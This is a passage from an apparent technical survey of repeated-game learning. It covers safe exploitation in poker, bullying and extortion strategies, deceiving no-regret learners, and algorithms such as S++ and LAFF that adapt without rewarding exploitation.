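The restarts reduce the gains far more. Each run begins with almost no weight on the learner, whatever the player found out in earlier runs. If the opponent plays rock for 100,000 rounds, a player who knows the length gives the learner full weight for 38 per cent of the match. With restarts, the last run is planned for 65,536 rounds but stops after about 34,000, when the learner's weight is only 11 per cent. Even the previous run gives the learner full weight only near its end.

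The proof suggests a way to keep the loss below a constant. If the second run starts with a quarter of its usual weight on the learner, the third with a ninth, and so on, the runs can lose at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … units in total, which is less than 1.65 however long the match lasts. This bound is an inference from the proof. The smaller starting weights also make exploitation even slower, because each later run needs more doublings to reach full weight.

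### Three problems in poker

In poker, many opponents make small mistakes in many situations, and a player may need a lot of evidence to be sure of any one of them. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent designed to act on partial evidence without depending on an accurate model of the opponent. The agent counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only if the whole confidence interval for an action's frequency is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals remain valid however often the agent checks them, so it doesn't need to fix the number of hands in advance. The chance of even one false alarm during a match is at most 5 per cent.

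The agent then calculates a response that would do well against an opponent who followed the model some of the time and played freely otherwise. Before using this response, the agent calculates how much it would lose per hand to an opponent who knew the response exactly, and rejects the response if that loss exceeds a set budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's gains, but it can't make the expected loss per hand exceed the budget.

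In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers use for testing, Li and Huang's agent gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for enough evidence to exploit the opponent fully. The agent that waited never started exploiting any of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and widespread. Another method used the same model but played a full best response some of the time and equilibrium otherwise. In the worst case, it would have lost 2.04 chips per hand, or 13.6 times the budget. Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands in three games and found no case in which their agent exceeded its limit.

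The loss budget applies to each hand, so the agent stays within it on average whenever the match ends. But the total it could lose grows with the match, reaching 120 chips over 800 hands at 0.15 chips per hand. Müller and colleagues' limit on the total loss stays constant when the match length is known. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had confirmed enough of its opponent's mistakes to act on them.

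Poker also hides some of the evidence, because a hand that ends in a fold doesn't reveal the opponent's cards. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, points out that playing more hands may not fix this. Suppose an opponent can only call a bet, which reveals its card, or fold. If the player counts only the hands in which it saw the card, it will conclude that the opponent never folds, and more hands will only make it more confident in this mistake.

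Although folded cards stay hidden, the player can estimate how often the opponent folds a given card if it knows how often the opponent receives that card. If the opponent gets a strong card in about 500 of 1,000 hands and the player sees it call with that card 400 times, the opponent must have folded the card about 100 times. This works only if the player never folds, so that it sees the opponent's card in every hand the opponent doesn't fold. Playing this way can lose a lot of money.

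Guo defines safe observation capacity as the greatest weight a player can put on reaching a particular hidden decision without its guaranteed payoff falling below a set floor. When the player can also make sure of seeing the opponent's cards, the number of hands needed to learn about a decision is inversely proportional to this capacity, all else being equal. Some decisions have a capacity of zero unless the player accepts a lower floor, so a player who insists on the original guarantee can never observe them. Against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, Guo's method of safe testing raised the guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692 with a million hands, a length few matches between strangers would reach.

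The opponent may also change during the match. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) starts with a fixed strategy and sets a budget for how far the agent can depart from it over the whole session. Each departure uses part of the budget, and the agent never refills it, even after large wins. If the opponent's recent actions differ enough from its longer record, the agent returns to the original strategy. Against weak opponents in Leduc, the agent gained an average of 0.0718 compared with that strategy, and it lost 0.0126 against its worst opponent in the tests. It could lose more against other opponents, because the budget limits changes in behaviour and does not directly limit losses.

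To use this budget well, the agent must judge whether a better opportunity might come later. It caught 78 per cent of valuable late opportunities, compared with 63 per cent for a version that considered only the current decision. But it needs the number of remaining hands as an input, which it would have to guess when the match length is hidden. If the agent guesses too high, it may save its budget for hands that are never played, and if it guesses too low, it may have nothing left when a good opportunity arrives.

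### Why safety is harder to define outside zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the security value is also the most a player can expect against an opponent who plays perfectly, so it is a natural standard for safety. In other games, an opponent can hurt the player at its own expense, and Damer and Gini note in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* that the security value can be lower than the payoff in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose a seller can either deliver working goods, which earns buyer and seller 2 each, or destroy them, which leaves both with 0. The buyer's security value is 0, although a seller who wants to earn as much as possible will always deliver. Guaranteeing 0 therefore protects the buyer very little. Damer and Gini instead let an agent choose a safety margin and combine it with its confidence in a prediction of the opponent's behaviour.

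The account can also prevent cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with an empty account has to defect, because cooperating might earn less than the security value of 1. If both players follow this rule, both earn 1 in every round and neither account grows. An initial allowance of 1 point would let both cooperate in the first round. Each would earn 3 points, bringing its account to 3, which is enough to keep cooperating.

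However, an allowance doesn't protect against a bully. A follower that always yields in Chicken still gets its security value, so its account never falls and the rule gives it no reason to resist.

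## How an opponent exploits an agent that adapts

An opponent can influence an agent that adapts to its play. It can commit to a demand and wait for the agent to give in, as a bully does in Chicken. It can tie the agent's score to its own, so that the agent earns more only by giving the opponent a larger gain. It can also build a misleading record and then depart from it. A hidden last round matters most to exploiters who must give something up before they profit.

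### Committing to a demand

As a reminder, these are the payoffs for Chicken in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Dare** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a follower plays the best response to the frequency of the bully's past moves. If the bully has dared in a share q of the rounds so far, the follower expects 0.5 − 0.25q from yielding and 1 − q from daring, so it yields once q is above two thirds. If the bully dares from the start, the follower yields from round two onward. If the bully yielded in the first five rounds, it has to dare eleven times before the follower yields, and both earn nothing in those eleven rounds.

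The bully doesn't need to know when the match will end. It dares in every round, and this is still its best move in the last one because the follower yields. Its only risk is the initial standoff. Let p be the constant probability that the match continues after each round, and k the number of rounds the follower resists. If taking turns would give each player an average of 0.625 per round, the bully does better by committing than by taking turns when pᵏ > 0.625. That requires p to be above 0.63 for one round of resistance, 0.91 for five and 0.95 for ten.

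Giving in too early can be a mistake. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* tested a general-purpose learner in Chicken against a stubborn opponent that yields only after the learner has dared three times in a row. The learner never held out that long and left its opponent the better role. With the payoffs above, three rounds of daring would have lost it 0.75 points compared with yielding, and it would have won them back in round four. But a learner has to hold out to find out whether its opponent will ever yield, and if the opponent never does, the learner loses 0.25 points for each round it holds out.

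Commitment also fails when both players try it. Slides from AT&T Labs-Research on Littman and Stone's work report results for another version of Chicken, in which a lone darer gets 3.5, mutual yielding pays 3 each and mutual daring pays 1 each. Their Bully program averaged 3.4 against two kinds of learner, which earned between 2.4 and 2.9 against each other, but two copies of Bully keep daring and get 1 each. The slides call the choice between learning and refusing to learn "meta-chicken". With the payoffs in the table, and assuming that two followers would take turns and that followers don't punish bullies, committing is better only if the opponent is more than 40 per cent likely to be a follower.

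### Extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, the alternating bully described earlier relies on a threat to defect for good if the follower ever defects. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a way to make such a demand without a drastic threat. The extortioner remembers only the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. By choosing these probabilities correctly, it fixes the relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does:

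s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1).

Here s_X is the extortioner's average payoff, s_Y is the other player's, 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. When χ = 3, the extortioner's surplus over the mutual defection payoff is three times the other player's.

The next table shows one strategy that does this. The surpluses are for a single round.

| Last round (extortioner, other) | Extortioner's surplus | Other's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × other's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
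|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Cooperated, defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Defected, cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each chance in the last column is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus the fourth column divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. The extortioner therefore becomes less cooperative whenever the other player has received more than its allotted share, and more cooperative when it has received less. Over a long match, these changes must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. The fourth column must therefore also average zero, which is the relation the extortioner wants. Dividing by a number larger than 26 would make it react more slowly but enforce the same relation.

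If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The cooperator then averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73, compared with 3 each under mutual cooperation. No other reply earns the cooperator more, and Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory doesn't help. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1. The alternating bully's average of 4 points to the follower's 1.5 corresponds to a factor of 6. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best possible average approaches 4.33, but the other player's falls towards 1, so the other player has less and less reason to cooperate.

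Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner playing against a learner that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. With an extortion factor of 5, the learner ended up cooperating fully in every run they tried, and the average scores were 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the learner. An opponent that understands the extortion can refuse, giving up points to make the extortioner lower its demand. Press and Dyson noted that refusing is pointless if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch".

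### Extortion when the match may be short

The extortioner can protect its share without knowing when the match will end. If it uses the strategy in the table and defects in round one, its expected total surplus after any number of rounds is at least its target of three times the other player's, and at most 26 points above that target. Adding up the changes in its chance of cooperating gives these bounds.

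A short match reduces the other player's reason to give in to an extortioner. The extortioner opens with a defection and begins to cooperate only gradually, so always cooperating does better than always defecting only if the match lasts at least five rounds. If the players know only the probability that the match continues after each round, that probability must be above 0.72 for always cooperating to do better.

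In *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, Ichinose and Masuda (2017) worked out how to enforce the relation exactly when each round is followed by another with probability p. The same results hold for an endless match with a discount factor of p. For the strategy above and p = 0.9, the extortioner defects first and divides each of the four probabilities by 0.9, which gives about 94, 56, 30 and 0 per cent. A player who always cooperates then averages 1.91 again, compared with 1.51 without the correction.

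No extortion factor can be enforced exactly unless the probability p of another round is above 1/2, and a factor of 3 requires a p of at least 9/13, or about 0.69. Smaller factors require a higher p. An extortioner can enforce any factor from about 1.3 upwards at p = 0.9, but only factors of 6 or more at p = 0.6. An extortioner that doesn't know p can't correct its strategy for it. It can still protect its own share with the uncorrected strategy, but that strategy rewards the other player less for cooperating.

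Extortion can also score worse than tit-for-tat if the other player takes a long time to give in. Suppose the other player would have cooperated with tit-for-tat at once, but defects against an extortioner for the first k rounds. Compared with mutual cooperation, the extortioner loses about 2 points in each of these rounds and gains about 0.73 in each later round, so it needs almost three rounds of compliance to make up for each round of resistance. If the other player resists for ten rounds and the match has a constant probability of continuing after each round, extortion is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 0.97.

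People do resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortioner or a generous strategy, which bears more of the loss when payoffs fall below those of mutual cooperation. The extortioners outscored every participant they played but earned less than the generous strategies. Participants refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, which reduced their own payoffs but reduced the extortioners' even more.

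In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate strategies did better than generous ones when the match was long enough and participants knew that they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate strategies averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's point about fixed strategies, since a person has little reason to punish a program that won't change its strategy. Extortioners may also meet equally inflexible opponents, such as the "unbending" strategies described in *Outlearning extortioners*. Against these, a higher extortion factor lowers the extortioner's own payoff.

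### Building a false history

Commitment and extortion work on an opponent that has understood the exploiter's strategy correctly, whereas Chang and Kaelbling's decoy program relies on the opponent misunderstanding it. In matching pennies, the learner shifts its probability of showing heads by a small fixed step each round, towards whatever seems best. If the step is 0.001, luring the learner until it always shows the same side takes 500 rounds and loses the program about 83 points. The program then switches to the winning reply and gains about 250 points over the next 500 rounds, while the learner slowly corrects itself.

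Given the learner's exact strategy and speed, the program would earn 1/6 of a point per round by repeating this cycle. It had to estimate them from windows of 5,000 rounds, and earned about half as much. This method works without a last round, but it needs a very long match. At a continuation probability of 0.999, fewer than one match in a hundred would last long enough to fill one window.

The program gained nothing from the cycle against multiplicative weights. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) explains why. It proves that in a zero-sum game, no opponent can average more than its own security value in the long run against an algorithm with no external regret.

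In other games, the exploiter's average payoff can be compared with the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to one fixed mixed action when the opponent plays a best response to it. In Chicken, this value is 1, the bully's payoff. Under mild conditions, an exploiter can come arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. It can sometimes earn much more if the learner has at least three actions and is *mean-based*, as multiplicative weights is. A mean-based learner nearly always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far.

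Their example is a game like this one, with the exploiter choosing the row and its payoff listed first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. It can't get this by committing to a strategy, because a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

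Now suppose the match lasts 1,000 rounds. The exploiter plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The table shows what each action would have earned the learner by then:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Exploiter's actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | about 490 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | about 990 |

At first the learner plays Left. After the switch, Left soon falls behind, but Middle's record is so bad that it takes the whole second half to recover. Until then Right looks best, so the learner plays it in almost every round and the exploiter gets 2 points each time.

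### Why low swap regret protects the learner

The learner in this example has no external regret. It earns about 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more over the whole match. But in the roughly 495 rounds when the learner played Right, the exploiter always played Bottom, and the learner would have earned 1 point more per round by playing Middle. This loss is included in the learner's swap regret, which is about 495. Swap regret is calculated by finding, for each action the learner played, how much more the best action would have earned in those same rounds, and then adding up these shortfalls.

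Deng and colleagues' proof that low swap regret prevents such exploitation also groups rounds by the learner's action. Over the rounds in which the learner plays Right, the exploiter's moves have some average mix. If the learner's swap regret is low, Right must be close to a best response to that mix. The exploiter therefore earns about what it would have earned by committing to the mix, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true of every other action, so the exploiter can't exceed the Stackelberg value by much over the whole match.

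The protection also requires low swap regret. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proved that for any learner without it, there is a game in which an exploiter earns more than the Stackelberg value, by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But if the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret. A no-regret learner in Chicken is therefore safe from this kind of deception, though an opponent can still bully it into swerving.

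*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard method for turning any algorithm with no external regret into one with no swap regret. But the guarantee limits only the average swap regret over a long match, so it may give a learner little protection if the match ends early.

### When the match ends before the deception pays

The exploiter in the three-action game has to know the match length to switch halfway. If the match ends at round 500, the exploiter has earned nothing. If the match continues past round 1,000 and the exploiter keeps playing Bottom, the learner switches to Middle, and the exploiter has lost all its winnings by about round 1,500.

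An exploiter that knows only the distribution of match lengths can still profit. Suppose it switches after round h, stops exploiting after round 2h, and from then on plays Top and Bottom with equal probability, which earns it about 0. If the match has the same chance of continuing after every round, the exploiter's expected gain is highest when h is the median match length. That gain is half of what it would expect if it knew each match's length in advance, or 500 points instead of 1,000 when matches last 1,000 rounds on average. This calculation ignores the few rounds the learner takes to notice each switch.

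In some games, the exploiter can use a plan that doesn't depend on the match length. A mean-based learner favors the action with the best record, so multiplying all the records by the same number doesn't change its choice. Deng and colleagues observed that if a series of moves returns every record to its starting value, or multiplies them all by the same number, the exploiter can repeat the series, making each repetition longer if necessary. It then earns the same average however long the match lasts, except that the match may end partway through a cycle.

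In the three-action game, the exploiter loses nothing while it builds the false history, because its best commitment would also have earned 0. Usually the exploiter has to give something up. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes a game where an exploiter that always chooses the best reply to the opponent's next move earns 1 per round. If it instead accepts 0 in one round, the opponent switches actions in the next, and the exploiter collects a larger payoff B. The opponent then returns to its first action, so the exploiter can repeat the cycle and average B/2 per round. Announcing a nearly equal mix of the two actions would earn about the same average, so the gain comes from planning ahead rather than from deception. Compared with taking 1 in every round, each attempt gives up 1 point now for a chance p of gaining B − 1 in the next round,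 where p is the continuation probability. The attempt does better on average only if p(B − 1) > 1. With B = 3, p must be above one half.

The same reasoning gives a rule for longer deceptions. If the exploiter gives up 1 point in each of k rounds and then collects G points more than it would otherwise have earned, deception pays on average only if pᵏG > 1 + p + … + pᵏ⁻¹. The table shows how large G has to be:

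| Rounds of preparation | If the match is certain to last long enough | Continuation probability 0.99 | Continuation probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 65 | 1,930 |

Hiding the match length hardly affects an exploit that takes one round, but it makes an exploit that needs long preparation worthless unless the match is very likely to continue after each round. Ahmadi and colleagues constructed a game in which the exploiter has only five actions but must play 12,901 rounds without gaining anything before the adapting agent makes the one mistake the exploiter can profit from. At a continuation probability of 0.999, about one match in 400,000 would last that long.

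One experiment measured how much deception typically gains in randomly generated games with payoffs between −1 and 1. The exploiter knew the match length and faced an opponent that always chose the action with the best record. Its gain over the Stackelberg value was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the players' payoffs were independent, where it was consistently low. The total gain grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Even against an opponent this predictable, finding an approximately optimal way to deceive it is NP-hard in general, including in zero-sum games.

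### Exploiting an opponent whose payoffs or rule are unknown

So far, the exploiter has known the learner's payoffs and how it learns. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies an exploiter that doesn't know a mean-based learner's payoffs. To find a good commitment, the exploiter has to try different mixed actions and see how the learner responds. But the learner responds to the exploiter's average play over the whole match, which makes it easy to mislead but also slow to study. If the exploiter has used an action in 20 per cent of 1,000 rounds and wants to see the response to 60 per cent, it has to play that action in each of the next 1,000 rounds.

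Earlier work had shown that the number of rounds needed to get close to the Stackelberg value in this setting can grow exponentially with the number of the learner's actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore set a lower target, a *local* Stackelberg equilibrium, which is a commitment that the exploiter can't improve much by changing it slightly. Their algorithm moves the average in small steps and detects where the learner changes its response. Under assumptions that exclude some games, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the number of actions. It still grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, and they proved that this is unavoidable. In a match of hidden length, an exploiter may therefore do better to accept a larger error.

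Ahmadi and colleagues considered the opposite case, in which the exploiter knows the payoffs but not the opponent's rule. The exploiter knows only that the rule is one of F candidates, each of which responds to how often the exploiter used each action in the last m rounds. Their algorithm prepares a sequence of 2m rounds for each candidate. The first half builds a history, and the second half takes advantage of the opponent's response to it. The algorithm then treats the sequences like slot machines with unknown odds, trying them all and gradually concentrating on the one with the highest payoff.

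With payoffs between 0 and 1, this earns at least half of the best possible total against the actual opponent, minus a term that grows as √(FmT) + m over T rounds. The factor of one half comes from including only the profitable half of each sequence in the guarantee. With ten candidates (F = 10) and a memory of five rounds (m = 5), √(FmT) exceeds half of the highest conceivable total until about round 200, even without a constant factor, so short matches have no meaningful guarantee.

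It also requires a "blank" action that always gives both players 0, so that the exploiter can clear the opponent's memory by playing it m times. Neither Chicken nor the prisoner's dilemma has such an action. The algorithm uses T to plan its trials, but an exploiter that doesn't know T could probably restart it with the doubling trick, because these opponents remember only the last m rounds.

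## Algorithms that adapt without rewarding exploitation

The simplest defence against an exploiter is not to adapt at all, but a player who never adapts also misses what it could earn from a weak or cooperative opponent. Powers and Shoham therefore set three goals for a learning algorithm to meet together:

- **Targeted optimality.** Against any opponent from a chosen class, the average payoff comes within ε of what the best response earns.
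- **Safety.** Against any opponent at all, it comes within ε of the security value.
- **Compatibility.** Against a copy of itself, it comes within ε of the payoff from some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.

Compatibility is a separate goal because two players who always defect are already playing best responses to each other. If the designer required only a best response, two copies of the algorithm could get stuck defecting.

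The algorithm may fail with a small probability δ, and it has a limited number of rounds to learn. Powers and Shoham's first algorithm targeted opponents that follow a fixed rule. Its learning time is proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs and ε is the permitted shortfall. With Axelrod's payoffs, a permitted shortfall of 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the learning time is 20,000 rounds multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

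### Leading first, following later

Their next algorithm, Manipulator, extends the target class to rules with limited memory. It begins as a leader, using a version of Godfather that picks an outcome giving both players more than their security values, plays its part of that outcome, and punishes an opponent who deviates. This version has a one-round memory, so a single round of punishment must outweigh the gain from deviating. If the opponent's behaviour fits a rule with limited memory, Manipulator switches to a best response. If Manipulator's average payoff drops below its security value, it plays safely.

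In Powers and Shoham's tests, Manipulator earned more against a copy of itself than any other algorithm did. But each match lasted 200,000 rounds and only the last 20,000 counted, so the results don't include any payoff lost while learning in the earlier rounds.

*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, by Chakraborty and Stone, presents CMLeS, an algorithm for playing against opponents whose memory length is unknown. It needs only an upper limit on that length. CMLeS keeps a model of the opponent for each possible memory length and looks for the shortest length that predicts as well as any longer one.

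Suppose an opponent has two moves and remembers one round. It plays the first move with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which of the four possible outcomes came last. A model without memory must use one probability for all four cases, and even the best choice, 0.45, is off by 0.25 in two of them. With the settings from Chakraborty and Stone's experiments, their theorem requires about 1,200 visits to each outcome before CMLeS can rely on having found the right memory length, which takes nearly 5,000 rounds even for an opponent with a one-round memory.

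The main test of CMLeS was a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which the other two players defected whenever CMLeS had defected in the last five rounds. CMLeS found their memory length after about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally by round 16,000. In a second test, the other players followed this rule half the time and otherwise moved at random. An older algorithm's list of candidate opponents included the real ones, but it also included a strategy with a ten-round memory, so the algorithm tried to explore more than a billion possible ten-round histories.

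CMLeS also shows how hard it is to meet all three goals. As first published, it could settle on a limited-memory model of an opponent whose strategy was not limited-memory, and keep earning less than the security value. Chakraborty and Stone corrected this by adding regular checks, after each of which the algorithm plays safely until it has made up any shortfall. In self-play, the version they describe in full settles on an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means permanent defection.

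### Starting with high hopes

*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) presents S++, an algorithm for matches of unknown length that may last only tens or hundreds of rounds. S++ chooses among ready-made strategies called experts. Leader experts try to establish a simple pattern, either the same pair of moves every round or an alternation between two pairs, and punish an opponent who profits by deviating from it. Follower experts go along with such a pattern, learn a best response, or play safely. In the prisoner's dilemma, S++ has four leaders and eight followers.

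Trying twelve experts in turn uses up many rounds and confuses an opponent who is trying to adapt. S++ therefore begins with the experts that could earn the most. It considers only experts whose potential payoff reaches its current aspiration level, which moves 1 per cent of the way towards the actual payoff in each round. In Crandall's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2. If the aspiration level starts at 0.6 but S++ earns 0.2 per round, the level falls to 0.5 after 29 rounds, and S++ can then try an expert that takes turns with the opponent at defecting.

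None of this depends on the match length, but safety requires a long match. S++ switches to safe play only when its total is 100 points below what it would have earned by getting the security value every round. In this game it can fall behind by at most 0.2 points per round, so it can't switch before round 500.

Crandall measured success by "disappointment", which is policy regret with the experts, rather than single actions, as the alternatives. As with policy regret, no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. But against twelve known algorithms in ten games, S++ brought its average disappointment below 0.05 per round within 1,000 rounds.

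Two extensions keep the same basic design. *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) describes S#, which exchanges messages with its partner and considers only experts that fit the partner's latest proposal, so it can narrow the choice before its aspiration falls. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) applies experts to games in which each round has many steps, such as two households sharing a limited electricity supply. One of these experts tries to keep the two players' payoffs equal, even if this lowers its own, so that the other player gains nothing by breaking an agreement.

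### Why these algorithms pay bullies

An opponent who always dares in Chicken follows a fixed rule, and the best response is to yield. Targeted optimality therefore requires an algorithm to yield to this bully if its target class includes fixed rules. S++ takes longer to yield because it tries more ambitious experts first, but it also has a follower expert that will yield.

This is sensible if the opponent would have dared anyway. But an algorithm that gives in can lead the opponent's owner to choose a bullying strategy. DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm called LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) that adapts to other opponents but does not reward bullies.

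### Choosing a fair outcome

LAFF uses the egalitarian bargaining solution as its standard of fairness for recognising exploitation. This solution makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values as large as possible. In Chicken, the players achieve this by taking turns at daring, which gives each an average payoff of 0.625. A public random signal, such as a coin toss, can settle whose turn it is.

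The egalitarian solution doesn't always maximise the players' total payoff. Suppose two players with security values of zero can choose between an outcome that gives them 8 and 2 points and one that gives them 2 and 4. The egalitarian solution uses the first outcome a quarter of the time, so each player averages 3.5 points per round, for a total of 7. Always using the first outcome would give them a total of 10.

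LAFF can ask for this outcome only if it can enforce it. If the opponent's fair payoff is u, its security value is s and the most it can gain by departing once is r, then punishing for K rounds is enough when

K(u − s) ≥ r + ε,

where ε is a small positive margin. Mutual cooperation in Axelrod's game gives 2K ≥ 2 + ε, so LAFF has to remember and punish for at least two rounds. In Chicken it needs no extra punishment, because an opponent who departs from turn-taking immediately loses at least 0.25.

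### How LAFF works

LAFF has four experts and uses them in a fixed order, starting with the most ambitious targets. The follower appears three times in the order because a best response to a fixed rule could earn anything from the security value to more than the bully's payoff.

| Order | Expert | Target per round in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follower | 1 |
| 2 | Bully | 1 |
| 3 | Follower | 0.625 |
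| 4 | Egalitarian leader | 0.625 |
| 5 | Follower | 0.25 |
| 6 | Safe play | Last in the list |

After each block of rounds, LAFF compares the current expert's average payoff with the target. It switches experts only if the average is too low to be explained by bad luck or slow learning. It allows less for these the longer the expert has been in use.

The follower and the safe player also test for exploitation. The follower learns a best response by reinforcement learning. If its average shows that even this response would earn less than the fair payoff, it switches to enforcing the egalitarian solution, and does so again on each of its later turns. The safe player makes the same switch if the opponent is earning more than the opponent's fair share.

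In Chicken, with 0.625 as the fair payoff, the long-run results should be:

| Opponent | What LAFF settles on | LAFF's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower that accepts any terms | Daring | 1 | 0.25 |
| Follower that insists on the fair payoff | Taking turns | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Copies LAFF's last move | Alternating | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Always dares | Taking turns alone | 0.125 | 0.5 |

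Against a bully that always dares, LAFF yields on the bully's turns to dare and dares on its own. The bully gets 0.5, less than the 0.625 it could have had by taking turns. But LAFF gets only half of its security value, so it gives up safety in Powers and Shoham's sense by refusing to reward the bully. LAFF also readily bullies followers that have no standard of their own.

### What the theorem guarantees

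DiGiovanni and Tewari's definition of non-exploitability covers opponents that follow a fixed rule with limited memory. Such an opponent is exploitative if even the best response to it earns clearly less than the fair payoff, and if the opponent would earn more than its own fair payoff against safe play. An algorithm is non-exploitable if no exploitative opponent can average more than its own fair payoff against it in the long run.

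The theorem states that, with high probability, LAFF is non-exploitable whenever it can enforce an egalitarian solution. It also bounds LAFF's regret by an amount that grows roughly as T^(2/3). The benchmark for regret depends on the opponent:

- the best response, against a rule with limited memory that allows LAFF at least the fair payoff;
- the bully's payoff, against a follower that accepts any terms;
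- the fair payoff, against a follower that insists on it;
- the security value, against an unpredictable opponent who doesn't earn too much when LAFF plays safely.

The guarantee has to leave out opponents such as the steady darer, since LAFF can't both punish them and keep its regret low.

The bound is loose in short matches. LAFF tracks recent moves and random signals, so a game with two moves per player has 64 possible situations with one round of memory and 1,024 with two. If the unstated constant in the bound were 1 and δ were 0.05, the bound would fall below the largest possible regret only after about 2,400 rounds with one round of memory and about 50,000 with two. The prisoner's dilemma needs two rounds of memory because LAFF has to punish for two rounds.

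### Tests in eleven games

DiGiovanni and Tewari ran LAFF and seven other algorithms against one another in 11 games, with 50 trials of 200,000 rounds each. The games came from six families with different kinds of equilibrium, and payoffs ranged from 0 to 1. One opponent used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each move in each situation. The table shows average payoffs over all the games.

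| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | Q-learning | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Bully | S++ | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Bully | Manipulator | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Bully | LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Bully | Bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| LAFF | LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A player who knows the opponent will use LAFF does best by using LAFF too, in either role. M-Qubed, a reinforcement learner, earned only 0.01 or 0.02 less against LAFF than LAFF itself did. Bully earned far less, so LAFF discourages bullying in these games.

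Refusing to reward exploitation lowers LAFF's own payoff when the other side has already committed to Bully. In that case, a player in the second role gets 0.49 with LAFF and 0.63 with Q-learning. The loss is worthwhile only if the refusal influences which algorithm the other side chooses, which requires the other side to know about it or to learn from earlier matches.

A population simulation modelled this kind of influence by making algorithms that earned more against the current population more common in the next generation. Averaged over 1,000 runs, LAFF eventually made up the whole population. The simulation scored each algorithm by the lower of its average payoffs in the two roles, which favours algorithms that do about equally well in both.

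Bully against Q-learning is also an equilibrium, like LAFF against itself, because neither side could earn more by switching to another of the eight algorithms. But if both sides choose Bully, the better role in that pairing, both do badly. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that people would find it easier to agree on LAFF because they wouldn't have to decide who plays Bully.

In most games LAFF's regret levelled off, as the theorem predicts. But in three games it kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, against both Q-learning and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. DiGiovanni and Tewari think the tests for switching experts may be the cause. The tests depend on quantities that a player can't know, so the researchers tuned them on four other games. In another game, Manipulator seemed to use an exploitative strategy against LAFF, which punished it and incurred more regret as a result.

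### When the match ends before LAFF reacts

LAFF uses the match length T to set how strict its tests are. A player who doesn't know T could use the doubling trick to restart LAFF, but each restart would bring back the follower, which yields until new evidence of bullying has accumulated.

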